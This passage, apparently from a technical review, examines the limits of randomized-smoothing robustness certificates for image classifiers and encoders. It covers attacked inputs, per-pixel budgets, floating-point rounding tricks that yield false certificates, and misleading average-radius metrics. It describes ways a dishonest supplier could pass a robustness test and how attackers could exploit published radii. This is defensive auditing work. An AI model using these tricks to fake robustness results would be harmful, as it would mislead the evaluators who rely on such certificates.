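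Choosing a noise level separately for each image can also invalidate the guarantee. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) constructs a case where the certified ball around one point contains another point that gets a different noise level and a different answer. It also describes a fix from earlier work, in which the system stores every ball it has certified, gives later inputs inside a ball the same class, and shrinks new balls so that they do not overlap old ones. The answers then depend on the order in which images arrive, so two servers with separate memories can return different answers for the same image.

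An auditor can test for most of these mismatches by saving a few hundred of the noisy images used for certification, along with the model's answers, and running the images through the deployed pipeline. The answers should match, apart from rare ties.

### 3. Which image was certified?

Researchers certify clean test images, but a live system receives an image y that may be an altered version of an unseen original x. Suppose the attacker's change has length at most r. If the operator computes a voting certificate at y with a radius larger than r, then x lies inside the certified ball. The smoothed classifier must then give x and y the same answer, so the attack has not changed the decision.

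This reasoning needs a limit on the size of the attack, which the certificate cannot supply. Suppose a photograph of a cat is 0.3 from the decision boundary. An attacker moves it by 0.9, into the region where the smoothed classifier answers "dog", and the altered image gets a certified radius of 0.5. The certificate is valid, because no change smaller than 0.5 alters the answer "dog". It shows only that the original would also have been classified as "dog" if the attacker had moved it by less than 0.5. Cullen and colleagues observe that attacked images may tend to have small radii because they lie close to boundaries, but no theorem guarantees this. They consider the absence of a certificate the only reliable warning.

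The cosine bound for averaged embeddings gives a weaker assurance for received images. In a test on clean images, it keeps the attacked image's averaged embedding, which the head receives, close to the clean image's raw embedding. But a live operator can compute the Gaussian robustness score S only for y. With y in place of the clean image and the unseen original x in place of the attacked one, the bound becomes

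cos(f̂(x), f(y)) ≥ 2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S(y)) − r/σ) − 1

Here f is the raw encoder and f̂ is the averaged one. The head now receives f̂(y), and the operator wants to know that it is close to f(x), but neither vector appears in the inequality. For example, an encoder could return a vector v everywhere except in a tiny region around x, where it returns −v. If the received image y is just outside this region, its score is almost exactly 1 and its averaged embedding is almost exactly v, but f(x) is −v. The operator could detect the problem from the score at x, but doesn't have x.

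Part of the guarantee still holds for heads with a known margin. If the operator computes a decision radius from the margin of f(y), the smoothed system gives the same decision for every image within that radius. This includes x and y, so their decisions agree, as they do with a vote. However, the operator can no longer link that decision to the answer the original, unsmoothed system would have given for x. A chatbot has no known margin, so its operator has only a statement about the wrong pair of vectors.

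The distance bound is usually better for comparing the averaged embeddings of x and y because it is symmetric in x and y. For a score of 0.96 at y and an attack of length 0.5σ, the cosine bound places f̂(x) within 38 degrees of f(y). Since f̂(y) lies within 23 degrees of f(y), the averaged embeddings could be up to 61 degrees apart. The distance bound limits this angle to 25 degrees, before any allowance for sampling error.

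### 4. Does the certificate cover the likely attacks?

A Euclidean certificate covers only tiny changes to each pixel when the attacker can alter the whole image. Cullen and colleagues prove a general version of the conversion between such limits on the size of a change. They also warn that an attacker who measures size differently from the defender may find successful attacks that look small.

Gaussian noise suits Euclidean distance, but it is difficult to find another kind of noise that does better against per-pixel attacks. Suppose an image has n colour values and the noise on each has root-mean-square size s. The attacker moves every value up or down by ρ, following a pattern of plus and minus signs. Suppose also that a classifier subtracts the clean image from its input, multiplies each difference by its sign in the pattern and adds up the results.

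1. The attack raises this sum by ρn, because all n changes add up.
2. The noise contributes much less. For a random pattern, positive and negative terms mostly cancel, so for at least one pattern the noise contributes a root-mean-square total of at most s√n.
3. Let the classifier answer A if the sum is below ρn/2 and B otherwise. If s is much smaller than ρ√n, nearly all noisy copies of the clean image get the answer A and nearly all noisy copies of the attacked image get B.

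No certificate based only on the vote share can exclude this classifier. By Chebyshev's inequality, a vote share of p can therefore certify a per-pixel budget of ρ only if

s > ½ · ρ · √(n(1 − p))

For a budget of 16/255 on a LLaVA-sized image and a vote share of 99%, the noise level s must exceed 1.8, where pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A vote share of 99.9% lowers this to 0.58, which is still enough noise to obscure most of the picture.

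In 2020, Blum and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues each published theorems showing that per-pixel certificates become harder to obtain as the number of pixels grows. Wu and colleagues cite the first two, along with a 2021 extension to a large family of noise distributions, but note that smoothing was still the best certified defence available.

One way to address these limits is to collect more information than a single vote share. In *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022), Li, Zhang and colleagues also count votes under a second noise distribution. The second count rules out some of the worst-case classifiers on which the limits depend, so the same network can get a larger certified radius. The size of the increase depends on the network, and a 16/255 budget is still far larger than the radii in the experiments described so far.

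The number of pixels can limit Euclidean certificates as well. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) gives an example in which the largest radius at any noise level falls as the dimension rises. Suppose a class fills a ball of radius 1 around an image. Noise has a length of about σ√n, so most noisy copies leave the ball once σ exceeds 1/√n. For a 32 by 32 pixel colour image, that threshold is σ = 0.018, and with 100,000 copies the certified radius there cannot exceed 0.07, although the true distance to the boundary is 1. Real classes are not balls, and networks trained on noisy images do far better. But if the average radius falls as σ rises, as it did somewhere between σ = 0.5 and 1.0 in that paper's experiments, the noise is probably moving too many copies out of their class.

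### 5. Is the arithmetic sound?

The proofs assume exact real numbers, but computers round them. When a program adds noise to a pixel value, the rounding can leave a trace of the original value that a classifier can detect.

Voráček and Hein build a classifier for a single number that subtracts 210/255 from its input, adds 210/255 back, and returns 1 if the result exactly equals the input. With σ = 0.5, noisy copies of 210/255 pass this test practically every time, but only 46% of noisy copies of 0 do. Using 100,000 noisy copies, the standard method certifies a radius of at least 1.26 around 210/255. This certificate is wrong, because the smoothed classifier gives a different answer at 0, which is only 0.82 away.

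The trick also works on whole images. For any chosen image, Voráček and Hein construct a classifier with a certified radius of 3.81 at σ = 1. When they raise 512 randomly chosen colour values by 1/255, which moves the image a distance of 0.09, the vote share falls from nearly 100% to at most 20%. They also prove that one classifier can have a certified accuracy of 100% at radius 3 on 1,000 test images, even though each image has an adversarial example within distance 1. A dishonest supplier who knew the test set could combine this classifier with an ordinary network and pass an official robustness test.

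Tests on ordinary networks found no substantial errors in their certificates. The risk is therefore greatest when the supplier has a reason to cheat. Low precision is also a concern, because rounding errors are around 10⁻⁴ in half precision, compared with 10⁻⁸ in single precision.

Image files store whole numbers, so their repair rounds every noisy value to a whole number and treats the rounding as part of the base classifier. Cohen's theorem therefore still applies. The program draws the rounded values directly, using random integers and probabilities computed to high precision, because an ordinary noise generator makes rounding errors of its own and rounding its output would not be enough. In the example above, the certified radius falls to 0.6, which is correct.

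The repair hardly changes the results for ordinary networks. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 60.0% with the repair and 60.2% without. If the program draws the noise once and reuses it for every image, certifying an ImageNet image takes 8.67 seconds with the repair and 8.65 without. Drawing fresh noise for each image raises the time with the repair to 129 seconds.

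Reusing noise is safe for a fixed test set but requires more care in a live service. The confidence bound holds only if the noise is independent of the image, and an attacker who learned the stored noise could break that independence by designing an image to suit it.

Rounding also affects calculations that involve no noise. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched for adversarial examples just inside certified radii. For random linear classifiers, whose radius comes from the same formula as the margin of a linear head, they succeeded in about half of all cases when ordinary software computed the length of the perturbation, and in about 5% when they used a strict upper bound on that length. CROWN-type verifiers, like the one in REaaS, also made mistakes, and one wrongly approved 53 of 2,078 images for which the researchers already had an adversarial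 example.

Many of these violations are tiny, and some appear only in the thirteenth decimal place. Subtracting a small constant from every radius does not reliably fix them, because the error depends on the data and the number of operations. Jin and colleagues construct an extreme case where the error reaches about 1,000. Interval arithmetic, which carries guaranteed lower and upper limits through every step, reduced the attacks' success rate on linear classifiers to zero. It is easy to apply to a margin formula.

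Jin and colleagues also report that attacks on smoothing succeeded up to 21% of the time on handwritten digits, far above the permitted 0.1%. Anyone repeating such a test should recount the votes with many more noisy copies, because the vote can be almost tied near the edge of a certified ball and a small sample may show the wrong winner.

For an image encoder, the simplest check is to certify a few hundred images again with the integer method. The radii should barely change, and a large drop means the model is responding to rounding.

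### 6. Is the reported figure informative?

Many papers summarise robustness by the average certified radius, counting wrong answers as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) prove in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that a classifier that always gives the same answer can have an arbitrarily large average radius. The next table extends their example of a test set with two equally common classes, σ = 1 and α = 0.001. It compares a classifier that always gives the same answer with one that is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every image.

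| Noisy copies | Average radius, constant answer | Average radius, 90% right on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 1.26 |

The ranking changes twice as the number of copies grows, and the useless classifier ends up first. The average gives so much weight to near-unanimous votes that raising one image's vote share from 99% to 99.9% adds as much to it as raising another's from 0% to 76%.

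Sun and colleagues then deliberately exploited this weakness. They discarded hard training images, showed the easy ones more often and searched for noise that still fooled the network on them. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, the average radius reached 0.844, compared with 0.815 for the best earlier method and 0.534 for ordinary training on noisy images. Accuracy at radius 0 was 42.0%, almost ten points below that of ordinary noise training. But certified accuracy at radius 2.0 was 20.6%, compared with 6.0% for ordinary noise training, so the method does help when large radii are needed. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius, or the whole distribution of vote shares.

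The same caution applies to embeddings. In the COCO retrieval test with CLIP at σ = 0.25, the average radius is 0.100. Nearly half of that average comes from the 9.3% of images with a radius of at least 0.5, and these are the radii that don't fit the paper's formula.

Xia and colleagues also count an embedding as protected if its cosine with the clean embedding stays above 0.5. For a caption search, this threshold guarantees the decision only if the margin is at least 0.866, far more than similar captions allow. An auditor can judge the threshold by measuring the cosine between images of different classes. If that cosine is often above 0.5, an attack could replace one object with another and the embedding would still count as protected.

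Xia and colleagues' own attacks show that this threshold is only loosely tied to decisions. With the booster at σ = 0.5, perturbations of length 16 pushed the cosine below 0.5 on 99.4% of images for CLIP. In the classification test, the same type of attack at the same length left accuracy at 86.2%, almost unchanged from 86.8% at length 0.5. The flat accuracy is more likely due to a weak test than to the robustness Xia and colleagues infer from it, because the attack was designed to move the embedding, not to change the class. An attack aimed directly at the classifier would normally succeed more often as the allowed perturbation grows.

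Even an accurate figure may not make a system secure. Cullen and colleagues argue that words such as "guarantee" encourage users to drop other defences, and that certificates may currently provide more "security theater" than security. They answer the objection that partial protection is better than none by arguing that false confidence can cancel the benefit. Their mathematical points about attacked inputs and mismatched budgets are sound. Their claim about users' behaviour has less support, because it rests mainly on a comparison with privacy guarantees and not on studies of people who use robustness certificates.

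Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates can help attackers. Someone who knows an image's certified radius can skip all smaller perturbations and start searching just outside it. An attacker with the model's weights could compute the radius anyway, so the warning matters most for remote services. They advise showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. A provider that runs a service like REaaS cannot fully follow this advice, because its clients need the radii to certify their own heads.
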